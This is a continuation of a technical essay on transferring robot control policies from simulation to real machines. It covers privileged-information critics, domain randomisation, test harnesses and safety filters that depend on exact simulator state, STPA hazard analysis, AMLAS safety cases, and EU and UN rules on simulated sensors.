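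The difficulty disappears if the critic also receives the policy's memory z, which records whether the policy has read the sign. The value is then 0 before reading if the policy still guesses, and 1 after reading if it follows the sign, so δ for reading is −0.1 + 1 − 0 = 0.9. But the policy must first learn to use the sign. If it opens the right door with probability p after reading, the expected return from reading is 2p − 1.1, which beats guessing only if p is above 0.55. Early in training, the critic's low estimate for reading is therefore correct, and the policy has to keep reading the sign despite it.

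Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, build their method on a critic that reads both s and z. The policy imitates recorded actions, but actions that turned out better than average count for more. The method, asymmetric advantage-weighted regression, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,z,a)}{\beta}\right)\log \pi(a \mid z)\right]$$

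where the advantage A is the critic's value for action a minus its average value in that situation. Hu and colleagues derive this objective from the version for fully observed tasks. They also show that a critic reading only z generally can't learn the right values with the usual step-by-step updates.

One of their simulated tasks closely resembles the two doors. An arm with a camera on its wrist has to find an object and pick it up. The teacher receives the object's position and goes straight to it, so its student learned to head for the middle of the workspace. The student missed objects in the corners, outside the camera's view, and its success rate levelled off at 80%. The policy trained with the full-state critic learned to scan the workspace first and reached 100%.

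The method also worked on real robots, where extra sensors supplied the critic's signals during training. In one task, an arm had to pick up a sweet using only its joint readings and the sweet's initial position.

| Training method | Grasped | Picked up |
|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 47% | 41% |
| Weighted copying, critic without the extra signal | 71% | 55% |
| Weighted copying, critic with the extra signal | 94% | 89% |

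In four search tasks involving shelves and cabinets, the policy looked for an object and then handed over to π0, a general-purpose robot policy, to grasp it. The robot succeeded in 40% to 50% of attempts, compared with 0% to 40% when the policy was trained with a critic that had no extra signal. A hand-written program that searched every hiding place succeeded in 22% to 45%, but took three to seven times as many steps.

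The exponential in the objective can also favour lucky guesses. Suppose the recorded data contain reading the sign, opening the left door and opening the right door equally often, and the policy always follows the sign after reading it. Apart from a common factor, reading has the weight $e^{0.9/\beta}$. Each door has the average of $e^{1/\beta}$ and $e^{-1/\beta}$, since opening it is rewarded half the time. With β = 1, one round of training raises the share of reading from 33% to 44%. With β = 0.1, the share falls to 27%, because lucky openings get so much weight. A critic whose input doesn't include which door is rewarded would avoid this problem if it had learned the averages correctly. Anyone using the method on a task that requires searching should therefore try several values of β.

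### Limiting what the teacher sees

Teachers can also be easier to copy if they know less. In a two-dimensional version of the walk to the goal, Weihs and colleagues found that students did almost as well as possible when the teacher could see exactly as far as the students, but much worse when it could see slightly farther.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea in the CARLA driving simulator. Their teacher, LEAD, modifies an existing rule-based driver that reads the simulator's exact state. LEAD ignores road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view. It also drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and brakes for visible hazards nearby instead of relying on their exact speeds. Nguyen and colleagues then trained the same student network on equal amounts of driving from LEAD and from the original driver.

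The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced for every infraction, with a maximum of 100.

| Test | Student of the old teacher | Student of LEAD | Old teacher | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest6 v2, routes of about 2 km | 22.5 | 34.1 | 73 | 73 |
| Bench2Drive, routes of about 150 m | 83.6 | 84.9 | 97.0 | 96.8 |

The student's score on long routes rose by half, although the new teacher drove no better than the old one. The student scores are averages over three training runs, and the gain on long routes is much larger than the variation between runs. The gain on short routes was small, perhaps because errors have less time to build up.

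The experiment changes both what the teacher can see and how cautious it is, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. Hiding information from a rule-based driver also wouldn't necessarily make it demonstrate how to search for that information. In the example of the two doors, a teacher that no longer had the answer would read the sign only if someone had written a rule telling it to or had trained it under the same restriction.

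The student also lacked route information. The teacher followed a detailed path, but the student got only one target point at a time. Changing how the network used that point, then adding the previous and next points, raised the score on long routes from 34 to 42. With more data, a larger network and more sensors, the best student reached 62, still below the teacher's 73. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to imitation itself, because the student never learns to recover after leaving the route. They haven't tested LEAD's students on a real car.

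### Measuring the signal in a laboratory

A laboratory may be able to measure a signal that no finished robot can. Chen and colleagues used this for a robot hand that turns objects with its fingertips. In simulation, a policy that read the object's position and orientation earned a rotation reward of 169, compared with 142 for one with only joint readings. The finished hand cannot measure the object's position and orientation. It has 368 touch sensors, but these are hard to simulate.

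Chen and colleagues trained the policy in simulation with the object's pose as an input. They then ran it on the real hand, where four cameras tracked a marker on the object. During these runs they recorded the touch readings and the short list of numbers that the policy computed from the pose. They trained a new network to produce the same list from touch and joint readings, and used it in place of the cameras. As in DAgger, they collected more data with the new network in control.

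The hand rotated objects 182% better than it did with policies that used only joint readings. With a cube, the touch-based student outperformed its teacher. Chen and colleagues attribute this to drift in the camera-based pose estimate, which affected only the teacher.

The evidence is weaker for a harder task, in which the hand had to turn an object to a series of requested orientations. With touch, the hand reached an average of 3.3 orientations before dropping the object, compared with 2.1 without touch. But each version had only ten trials, and results varied by about two orientations from trial to trial, so the difference could be chance.

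The method works only if touch contains roughly the information that the pose did. To check this, Chen and colleagues used the student's internal numbers to estimate how far the object had turned. The average error was 0.26 radians with touch and 0.95 without it.

### Taking the signal away partway through

Some projects let the policy use the signal at first and remove it later. He and colleagues mention methods that remove it gradually during training. Removing the signal later doesn't always work. In Hu and colleagues' search task, one policy could read the object's position during training but was penalized for relying on it, and its performance collapsed when the signal was gone.

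Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic RSR*, use a similar sequence with an AI model that writes robot programs. Another model first rebuilds a real workspace as a simulation from a video. GPT-6 Astra then develops a program for the task in three passes:

1. The program may read the exact positions and orientations of objects, so that the model can work out the steps.
2. That access ends, and the program has to locate objects from camera images.
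3. The simulator also varies the objects' starting positions, the camera's position and calibration, and how accurately the arm moves.

Each pass starts a new conversation that includes the previous program and notes on what worked and what failed. On the real robot, the model must locate everything again and may not reuse coordinates from the simulation.

The programs solved 10 of 18 tasks in simulation, and 8 of those 10 also succeeded on real arms. The second pass exposes a dependence on exact positions before any hardware trial, much like Aggarwal and Welleck's restricted key. It is unknown whether the first pass helps, because no ablation isolates the removal step. Testing this would require a comparison with a model that works from images from the start and gets the same total time. The 80% transfer rate comes from only ten tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44%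 to 97%.

### Randomising what the simulator gets wrong

An older approach doesn't require removing the signal. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997), Nick Jakobi asked how a crude simulation could produce controllers that work on real robots. He evolved controllers by repeatedly selecting and altering the best ones. This process favors controllers that use anything in the simulation that raises their score, including features that don't exist in reality.

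Jakobi divided a simulation into two parts. A small "base set" contains the features that the task needs and that the designer has modelled on the real robot. Everything else is a by-product of the programming, and the simulation varies it at random from trial to trial. A controller that relies on a by-product scores well in some trials and badly in others, so selection removes it. The simulation also varies the base set slightly to cover measurement errors. Jakobi called these minimal simulations because the designer has to model only the base set carefully. The resulting controllers worked on a small wheeled robot doing a simple memory task and on a robot that steered towards a triangle rather than a square.

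Pinto and colleagues' images are a later example. Their simulator couldn't reproduce the look of a real laboratory, so they varied the textures, lighting, depth readings and camera position. Policies trained without this variation worked perfectly in simulation but failed all 15 real trials. When the researchers varied the textures and lighting but kept the camera position fixed, the arm succeeded at only one task, moving the block to a target, in four out of five trials.

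For a simulator-only input, the variation must be large enough to make the input useless. Suppose a policy gets the true velocity v plus independent noise of standard deviation σ. In the best linear estimate of v, this reading has the weight

$$w = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(v)}{\operatorname{Var}(v) + \sigma^2}$$

The H1 policy trained on the exact velocity plus random errors of up to 0.1 m/s, which have a standard deviation of 0.058 m/s. If the robot's velocity varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, the best weight on the noisy velocity input is still 0.987, so the noise does almost nothing to reduce reliance on it. Lowering the weight to 0.01 would take noise with a standard deviation of about 5 m/s. Replacing the input with a random number unrelated to the velocity is easier and makes the best weight zero.

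The owner of the 23-joint G1 could do this with all 45 problem inputs and keep the network's 123 slots. After enough training, the policy should largely ignore whatever the real robot's software puts in those 45 slots, as long as the values stay within the range used in training. Deleting the inputs is cleaner if the network's size can change.

Lee warns that randomising training conditions too widely may make a policy cautious and imprecise, even on the robot it was meant for. He advises measuring the important properties first, then varying only what remains uncertain. Randomising also cannot replace information that the task needs. If the sign between the two doors is random, no training method can get an average above zero.

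## When does a simulated test count as evidence about the real machine?

Even when a policy reads no simulator-only signal, its test results can depend on one, because the test harness may read it. The harness is the software that starts each run, ends it and computes the score. Some harnesses also reset the robot, correct its position estimate or stop it before a collision. If a harness uses the simulator's exact state for any of these, the test measures the policy together with help it won't have on the real machine.

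### Scoring a run and helping it along

Using the simulator's exact state to score a run is legitimate, since the simulator can determine whether the gear is on the shaft better than a camera can. An engineer can always log the exact state and compute the score after the run without changing how the robot moves. If withholding the state until the end does change how the robot moves, the harness was using it to help the robot during the run.

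Ending a run is a borderline case. Stopping at a collision does no harm if the run has already failed, but stopping at a success can hide faults. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated delivery vehicle whose test runs end when it reaches the goal, hits the obstacle or runs out of energy. A vehicle that can't tell it has arrived scores as well as one that can, and the test misses any collision that would have happened a second after arrival. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in simulation by giving their AI model no success signal, so it has to judge from images whether it has finished.

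Resets can hide slow errors. Shehata's dancing robot ended up 1.5 metres from its starting point after almost ten minutes. If a test harness had restarted the run every 20 seconds and set the position estimate to the exact value each time, the displacement would have averaged about 5 cm per run.

Protective software in the test harness can hide the most policy failures. If the harness brakes the robot whenever its exact distance to a person becomes small, a policy that never brakes can complete 10,000 runs without a collision. The test report should therefore count every intervention as a policy failure. If the real robot will have the same protection, engineers should test the policy and the protective software together, with the software reading the robot's own sensors.

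### A robot that brakes for people

Suppose a robot moves at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s² when a person is within 0.5 metres. If v is its speed, a its deceleration and τ the delay between the person crossing that line and the brakes acting, the robot needs a distance of

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With the simulator's exact distance and no delay, the machine stops in 0.375 metres, 0.125 metres short of the person. With 0.2 seconds of sensing delay, it travels 0.3 metres before it starts to brake. It then needs 0.675 metres in total but has only 0.5, so it hits the person at about 1 m/s.

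The exact-distance test would pass every time, even if repeated a million times, but its result depends on the sensing delay, which the test sets to zero. The robot can tolerate a delay of only 0.083 seconds. A camera that takes ten pictures a second leaves 0.1 seconds between them, so the delay can exceed that limit before any software processes the image.

The engineers could start braking at a greater distance or limit the speed to 1.2 m/s, at which the robot stops just in time despite the delay. Neither change is enough if the person is walking towards the robot. A person walking at 1 m/s covers 0.7 metres in the 0.7 seconds the faster robot takes to react and stop. A simulation in which people only stand still would not reveal this problem, even with a perfect model of the camera.

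### Safety filters that assume an exact state

A braking rule like this is a simple safety filter, software that passes on the policy's commands unless they would lead to danger. More general filters come with a mathematical proof. Many use a control barrier function h(x), a safety margin that is positive when the state x is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter changes the command u as little as it can while keeping

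$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it, so it never falls below zero. (The general theory allows other increasing functions in place of the constant α.)

A robot approaches an obstacle at speed u and must stay at least 0.5 metres away. If d is its distance from the obstacle, the margin is h = d − 0.5 and the condition becomes u ≤ α(d − 0.5). The robot slows down as it approaches and never gets closer than 0.5 metres.

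The proof requires the condition to hold at the true state, but the real filter has only an estimate of that state. If the measured distance is 0.3 metres too large, the filter lets the robot come within 0.2 metres of the obstacle. A delay has the same effect, because at 1.5 m/s a reading that is 0.2 seconds old is wrong by 0.3 metres.

The remedy is to restate the condition for the measured state. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced the method, and Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, applied it to a Segway. If the estimate x̂ differs from the true state by at most ε, the filter has to satisfy

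$$\dot h(\hat x,u) - \big(a + b\,\lVert u\rVert\big) \ge -\alpha\, h(\hat x)$$

The terms a and b are both proportional to ε. They cover how much the error could change the safety margin, the machine's motion without a command, and the effect of the command. In the obstacle example, b is zero and a is αε, so the speed limit is

$$u \le \alpha\,(\hat d - \varepsilon - 0.5)$$

The true distance is at least the measured distance minus ε, so the robot stays outside the line, but it may stop earlier than necessary. With ε at 0.3 metres, the robot stops 0.3 metres early if the reading is correct, and 0.6 metres early if the reading is 0.3 metres too small.

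Cosner and colleagues simulated a Segway moving at 1 m/s with a position estimate 0.4 metres behind its true position. The Segway left the safe region after three seconds with a filter that assumed the estimate was correct, but stayed inside with the restated condition. They also tested the method on a real Segway that estimated its state with an onboard stereo camera.

Large errors are harder to handle. If a robot can't tell which side of a pillar it is on, no single swerve is safe for every position it might be in. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compared several filters on a simulated drone, with 1,000 runs for each.

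| Filter | Collisions or other violations | Ran out of time | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the estimate | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Adds an adaptive safety term at the estimated state | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Requires a command that is safe for every possible state | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Assumes the worst case only for motion without a command | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Uses a neural network to set the safety term | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

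Rober and colleagues designed the last two. The fourth comes with a check that can confirm, after the filter chooses a command, that the command is safe for every state within the error bound. The neural version has no such guarantee. No violations in 1,000 runs means, with 95% confidence, a violation rate below about 0.3% under the simulated conditions.

They then tried the neural filter on a Unitree Go2 that had to pass two obstacles using only its onboard position estimate. The estimate understated the distance travelled by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot avoided both obstacles in all ten trials with the neural filter, and in seven of ten with the standard filter, which treats the estimate as correct. If the two filters were equally safe, all three collisions would still happen with the standard filter about one time in ten, so the count alone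 is weak evidence. The recorded paths are more convincing because they show the robot hitting obstacles that its estimate placed elsewhere.

The experiment also shows how much a robust filter still depends on its inputs. Rober and colleagues set the error bound to cover the drift they had seen in earlier runs and the error they had added. The Go2 didn't detect the obstacles itself. The researchers measured its starting position with motion capture and used that to give it the obstacle positions, which a robot in service would have to get from another source. They also used motion capture to check whether the robot had collided, which is a legitimate way to score the test.

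### Which part of the sensor chain does a test exercise?

Braking in response to a person depends on a camera, its mounting, a cable, a device driver, perception software and the policy. Each kind of test includes only some of these.

| Test | What it adds | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Injected object lists: the policy gets positions straight from the simulator | The policy's decisions | Any fault in sensing |
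| Simulated raw sensors, such as rendered images | The perception software | Faults of the real lens, mounting and cable |
| A second simulator | Different physics and sensor models | Errors that both simulators share |
| Replayed hardware logs | Real readings, with their noise and gaps | How the machine would respond to the policy's commands |
| Hardware in the loop | The onboard computer, and sometimes other devices | Faults in whatever is still simulated |
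| Running on the machine without authority to act | The whole sensor chain, live | Situations that only the policy's own commands would create |

The 0.2-second delay could go unnoticed through several of these steps. An injected object list has no delay unless someone adds one. Rendered images may not have one either, if the simulator pauses while the perception software runs. Replaying a log at its original speed reproduces the sensor's delay, provided the time stamps come from the device. Hardware in the loop adds the onboard computer's processing time. The whole delay appears only when everything runs together on the robot.

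Testing a policy in a second simulator can reveal that it exploits quirks of the first. But the second simulator can also supply an exact velocity, even if the real machine has no sensor to measure it, so passing in both simulators is no evidence that an input has a sensor.

Simulated raw sensors are only as good as the model behind them, and checking that model requires an independent reference. Li and colleagues rebuilt 18 real workspaces as simulations, with an average depth error of 8 cm. But they calculated the reference depths from the same videos they used to build the scenes so, as they point out, the 8 cm measures consistency with the video reconstruction, not with independently measured distances.

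A test report should list the parts that were real, because "hardware in the loop" can mean different things. Zhang, Badakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, use the term for tests in which the real onboard control unit replaces the simulated one. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, also expect such tests to account for sensor noise, which a real control unit alone doesn't provide.

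Zhang and colleagues drove real cars, one tenth of full size, around a laboratory while a simulator supplied pedestrians and traffic lights. The cars stopped when they should have. Their safety filter commanded a stop when a car came within 10 metres of a pedestrian or red light, on the simulator's scale, but no sensor on the car measured that distance. Motion-capture cameras supplied the car's position, and the simulator supplied the position of the pedestrian or light. The tests exercised the motors, tyres and network, but they gave no evidence about how a camera on the car would perform. Zhang and colleagues say that their system can't yet test control based on vision.

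Hawkins and colleagues call the last kind of test shadow deployment. Another controller or a person drives while the policy reads the live sensors and its commands go only to a log. For the braking robot, an engineer could compare when a person comes within 0.5 metres with when the policy commands a stop.

Shadow deployment works less well for a walking policy that reads its own previous action. In a shadow run, the robot has carried out another controller's action instead of the policy's. The policy therefore gets a combination of inputs that may never have occurred in training, and odd commands in the log may not predict odd behaviour in service. The remaining step is to give the policy control in a restricted setting, such as a test track with a safety driver.

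### Missing feedback in hazard analysis

Tests can only find faults that someone thought to include. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding dangerous situations in advance. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides it into four steps: define the losses to prevent, draw the control loops, list the commands that could be unsafe, and work out what could cause each one.

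For the braking robot, an unsafe action might be "the controller doesn't command a stop while a person is within stopping distance". The handbook requires this description to use the true situation, not the controller's belief about it. The analyst then asks how the controller could come to believe that the way is clear. One of the causes listed in the handbook is a sensor that doesn't exist, which is what an input audit looks for.

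| Cause | On the braking robot | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| No sensor exists | The distance came from the simulator | Trace the input |
| The sensor can't measure the quantity | A child stands below the camera's view | Place dummies around the edges of the view |
| The reading arrives late | The image is 0.2 seconds old | Time it on the robot |
| A default value replaces a missing reading | The software reports "no person" when no image arrives | Unplug the camera |
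| The reading is correct but misleading | The distance starts at the camera, 20 cm behind the bumper | Measure from the bumper |

The handbook's example of a misleading reading comes from an aircraft's automatic brake. If the wheels lock during landing, the measured wheel speed is zero even though the aircraft is still moving. A controller that takes zero wheel speed to mean the aircraft has stopped may then fail to brake.

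Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sorts the causes into four classes. Two cover unsafe commands, given after either adequate or bad feedback, and the other two cover commands that the machine doesn't carry out properly. His example is the Mars Polar Lander. When its legs unfolded during the descent, sensors in the footpads picked up the vibration and signalled a touchdown. The computer shut down the engines in mid-air, and the lander hit the ground at about 80 km/h.

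No component had failed. The vibration was within the design limits, and the sensors and computer met their specifications. An audit that checked only whether the touchdown input had a sensor would have found no problem. According to Thomas, the software lacked a requirement to keep the engines on unless there was an active landing indication, and the safety assessment missed this because it looked for component failures. An audit should therefore also record when each input's reading can be wrong while the device is working normally.

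### A safety case for the inputs

A safety case is an argument, based on such findings and test results, that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a policy's inputs, the argument needs five claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Every input has a source on this machine | Provenance records from the audit | A trace that ends in the simulator |
| The error and delay of each source stay within a stated bound | Recordings of the machine at work, with an independent reference | A reading outside the bound |
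| The tests used the same source, or a model with errors at least as bad | Harness code, settings and logs | A reset or safety filter that read the exact state |
| The machine detects a lost or frozen input in time | Runs with the sensor unplugged, covered or frozen | A robot that keeps moving too long |
| Any relevant change triggers a new audit | Checksums, part numbers and calibration dates | A replaced camera that nobody measured |

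The bound has to come from what the machine can tolerate. Suppose the engineers make the robot brake at 0.8 metres from a person instead of 0.5. If the person is standing still, the robot can then tolerate a total delay of 0.28 seconds. If the camera freezes just before the robot comes within 0.8 metres, the software has the same 0.28 seconds to detect the freeze and command a stop. A fault detector that waits a full second for a new image would be too slow, because the robot would travel 1.5 metres in that time.

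Simulation and hardware recordings support different parts of the argument. If B is the event that all input errors stay within the bound during a run, then

$$P(\text{collision}) \le P(\text{collision} \mid B) + P(\text{not } B)$$

Simulation can estimate the first term, but estimating the second requires recordings from the machine. Suppose 10,000 simulated runs with realistic errors produce no collision, and the errors stay within the bound in all 300 recorded runs on the robot. With 95% confidence for each, the first term is below 0.03% and the second is below 1%. Another million simulated runs would hardly change the sum of these two limits, while another 300 recorded runs without a violation would almost halve it. This assumes that the recorded runs are independent and typical of service, and that the simulator models everything else accurately, including the brakes.

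AMLAS, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, is a framework for making such an argument. Its six stages cover the scope, the safety requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment. In the deployment stage, engineers connect the model's inputs to sensing devices, check how long the data takes to arrive, and plan for wrong inputs. They also monitor whether the assumptions made during development still hold. For example, if a pedestrian detector is meant only for daylight, the car has to measure the light level and hand control back to the driver when it gets dark. The team repeats the deployment stage for every update.

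AMLAS is less specific about whether the tests used the right inputs. It requires evidence that the test platform sufficiently represents the operational one, but doesn't develop that claim. For integration tests in simulation, it also requires evidence that the simulation is representative, and notes that simulators often neglect effects such as laser reflections. A team could fill part of this gap by using its input audit to list where every input came from in each test.

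Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. Imrie and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning, where the simulator generates the data during training. They replace the data sets with plans for training, internal testing and independent verification. The data requirements then apply to the simulator, which must reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating conditions and have inputs that mirror those of the deployed system.

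### The objection that it becomes paperwork

A team can document all this without making the machine any safer. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, counts 34 pieces of evidence in the AMLAS process. With so many documents to complete, a team can easily accept a claim such as "the simulator is representative" without testing it.

Imrie and colleagues' own example gives the objection some support. Their vehicle reads 48 numbers from three sets of 16 range sensors, one set each for the goal, the unsafe zones and the obstacle. They state that the simulator, Safety-Gymnasium, can capture the vehicle and its environment perfectly. But *SPoRt* (2025), which uses similar inputs from the same simulator, notes that a real laser scanner probably couldn't tell a hazard from a goal. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy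 Method* (2020) calls the readings in Safety Gym, an earlier version of this simulator, "pseudo-lidar" because each sensor detects only one kind of object and software fills in its values.

A hazard in Safety Gym is also only a region on the map, with nothing for a laser to hit. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) describes moving a policy from that simulator to a real robot arm by converting the objects' locations into the readings that the policy expected. An auditor would therefore have to ask what supplies the locations. Imrie and colleagues leave tests on a physical robot to future work, so their example doesn't address that question.

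The example has other weaknesses. The vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, and it did so in 60.2% of 1,000 trials. But a vehicle with a true rate of 59% would do at least that well in more than one in five such tests. The printed formulas for the formal check also swap two codes, so as written they require a collision in at least 60% of missions and allow arrival in at most 10%. The reported results show that the team checked the intended properties despite this error.

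The process did reveal a real problem when it included a test that the vehicle could fail. An independent verification team started 250 trials close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6%, and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, above the limit of 20. Imrie and colleagues concluded that the plans for training and testing needed review. Nobody challenged the claim about the sensors or put it through a comparable test.

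Thomas reports similar benefits from a stricter way of writing STPA scenarios. The method often reveals flaws that nobody knew about, although it adds steps and takes longer to teach. He developed it, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

The objection is therefore right about claims that rest only on a signature. The best protection against such claims is the third column of the safety-case table, where the team states in advance what result would prove each claim wrong. Some of these checks are easy to run. To test whether the braking robot detects the loss of its camera signal, someone can drive it towards a foam dummy and pull out the camera cable.

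## What do standards and regulators ask about simulated sensors?

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires EU authorities to test how a driverless shuttle reacts to a fault in any individual unit before they approve it. Such a test is much like unplugging the shuttle's camera. It can't reveal an input that only the simulator supplied, because the shuttle has no unit for that input in which to create a fault. Finding that problem depends on other clauses.

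A rule could require a real source for every controller input, a validated model of every simulated sensor, or just a simulation that is credible overall. In their clauses on simulation, most standards and regulatory texts address the simulator's accuracy and leave the check of each input implicit. This is less true of their clauses on the machine itself.

### Which road rules apply in December 2026?

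The EU regulation is in force and covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, drive a fixed route between two hubs, or park themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment added provisions for automated valet parking and removed a limit on the number of vehicles authorities could approve. The clauses on inputs and simulation come from the 2022 text.

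The UN rules on self-driving cars do not yet bind manufacturers. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported a vote on 24 June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described it as approval of the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The vote covered two texts, each under a different treaty.

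UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose member countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. In a notice dated 30 July, the UN (2026) told those countries that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one fifth of them object within six months. It would enter into force on the day it is adopted, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country then uses its own national process to incorporate all or part of the text, or gives notice that it can't.

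Both texts grew out of UN guidance on testing automated vehicles, which combines simulation, track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, records a proposal to turn the guidance on simulation into formal provisions. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the result a "safety assurance" approach. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system and show that their tests are credible, but the draft sets few explicit performance figures. A June 2026 amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) also requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

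Industry standards make it harder to overlook a weak sensor, but they mostly assume that the sensor exists and leave developers to decide how to show that an input has one. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as low sun blinding a camera. It requires developers to look for the limits of their sensors and the conditions that expose those limits. UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) calls for a safety case and lists in detail what it should cover, including sensors and simulation. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI components, including the range of inputs that a component has to handle.

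### A list of inputs and a list of parts

One clause in the European Commission's 2022 text comes very close to requiring an input audit. Manufacturers must provide "a list of all input and sensed variables", with the working range of each and a description of how it affects the vehicle's behaviour. UN rules for electronic steering and braking systems required a similar list long before driving policies were trained in simulators.

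The clause requires each variable's range and effect, but not its source. Under other clauses, which cover the hardware, the manufacturer must list every unit of the driving system, show the signals that pass between units, and match each signal to a physical link. It must also state where each sensor sits, what surrounds it and how far its angle may be off. If the manufacturer changes a sensor or its mounting, it must notify the authority, which assesses the change. These requirements would cover the robot arm's camera from the gear-insertion task, where half a degree of misalignment used up the whole error allowance.

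An assessor could use these documents to do a complete audit by matching each variable in one list to the part that supplies it in the other, but no clause requires this. The assessment of the manufacturer's safety argument consists of "spot checks", which could easily miss a single variable without a source among dozens.

The list covers the inputs of the whole driving system, such as camera images, laser returns and wheel speeds. The learned policy may be one of many programs on the same computer, and it may read the output of another program. A manufacturer could therefore submit an accurate list of the vehicle's inputs that leaves out a number the policy depends on.

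### A shuttle that reads the road's friction

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a shuttle that drives at 30 km/h in a business park, in dry and wet weather and on packed snow. A learned policy decides when to brake, and one of its inputs is the friction coefficient μ of the road ahead. In training, the simulator supplied the exact value. The real shuttle has no sensor for it, so a programmer set the input to 0.8, the value for dry asphalt.

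If the brakes act at once and use all the available grip, the braking robot's stopping-distance formula reduces to

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where g is gravity. Suppose that the policy has learned to start braking two metres earlier than that. A pedestrian is standing in the road.

| Surface | Friction | Braking starts in simulation | Braking starts on the real road | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
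| Dry asphalt | 0.8 | 6.4 m away | 6.4 m away | Stops 2 m short |
| Wet asphalt | 0.5 | 9.1 m away | 6.4 m away | Hits the pedestrian at 9 km/h |
| Packed snow | 0.2 | 19.7 m away | 6.4 m away | Hits the pedestrian at 24 km/h |

In simulation, the shuttle stops two metres short on every surface.

To use these simulated results for approval, the manufacturer must complete the credibility assessment in the European Commission's regulation. This includes writing a "simulation handbook" that covers the simulation software, which the regulation calls a virtual toolchain, and the models in it. The middle column below lists what the handbook would need for one example, a model of the shuttle's camera. The last column applies the same steps to the friction input.

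| Step | What the manufacturer submits about a sensor model | What happens to the friction input |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Versions, changes, and a link from each result to the setup that produced it | The setup files show it, if someone opens them |
| Team | Evidence that the people who validate and use the model are competent | Missed |
| Description | Purpose, assumptions, limitations and required accuracy | Caught only if the manufacturer lists exact friction as an assumption |
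| Data pedigree | The real recordings behind the model, their quality, and how engineers calibrated it | Missed, because the friction data may be excellent |
| Verification | Code checks, numerical errors and a sensitivity analysis | Possibly ranked as unimportant |
| Validation | Comparisons with real tests, against stated thresholds | Caught on a wet track, missed on a dry one |
| Uncertainty | How errors in data, parameters and assumptions affect the results | Missed if the analysis treats the policy's reading as exact |

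"Data/input pedigree" refers to the data that engineers used to build and check the simulation, not to the provenance of the policy's inputs. If the manufacturer had measured the business park's friction with a special trailer and calibrated the simulated tyres perfectly, its documentation for this step would be adequate, even though the shuttle has no such trailer to measure friction.

The sensitivity analysis, which is meant to find the parameters that most affect the simulation's results, can be misleading. Friction should rank near the top for a braking vehicle, but the simulated policy receives the exact friction value and brakes earlier when the road is slippery. If the measured result is the gap between the stopped shuttle and the pedestrian, it stays at two metres whatever the friction, and the analysis shows no effect. Repeating the analysis with the policy's friction input fixed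 at 0.8 would show that friction does affect the gap.

Validation is the step most likely to reveal the error. The regulation suggests comparing quantities such as positions, time to collision and the moment when braking starts. The real and simulated shuttles would match exactly on a dry track, but on a wet one the real shuttle would start braking 2.7 metres later. The validation scenarios have to cover as much as possible of the conditions in which the manufacturer uses simulated tests, so validation of a shuttle approved for rain should include a comparison on a wet track. An engineer who saw the mismatch might still suspect the tyre model first.

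These rules have fewer requirements specific to simulated sensors than one might expect. Validation "may consist of one or more" of four options: checking individual models (the text names radar, laser scanner and camera models), the vehicle with its environment, the sensors with their environment, or everything together. A manufacturer could therefore check only the vehicle with its environment and never compare a sensor model with reality. Other clauses narrow this gap by requiring the validation data to cover whatever functions the toolchain is meant to simulate. But if the simulator gives the policy pedestrian positions directly, there is no sensor model to validate, and the omission should appear under limitations instead. The assessment also exempts some models from the full procedure, depending on how serious an error would be and how much the results influence the system.

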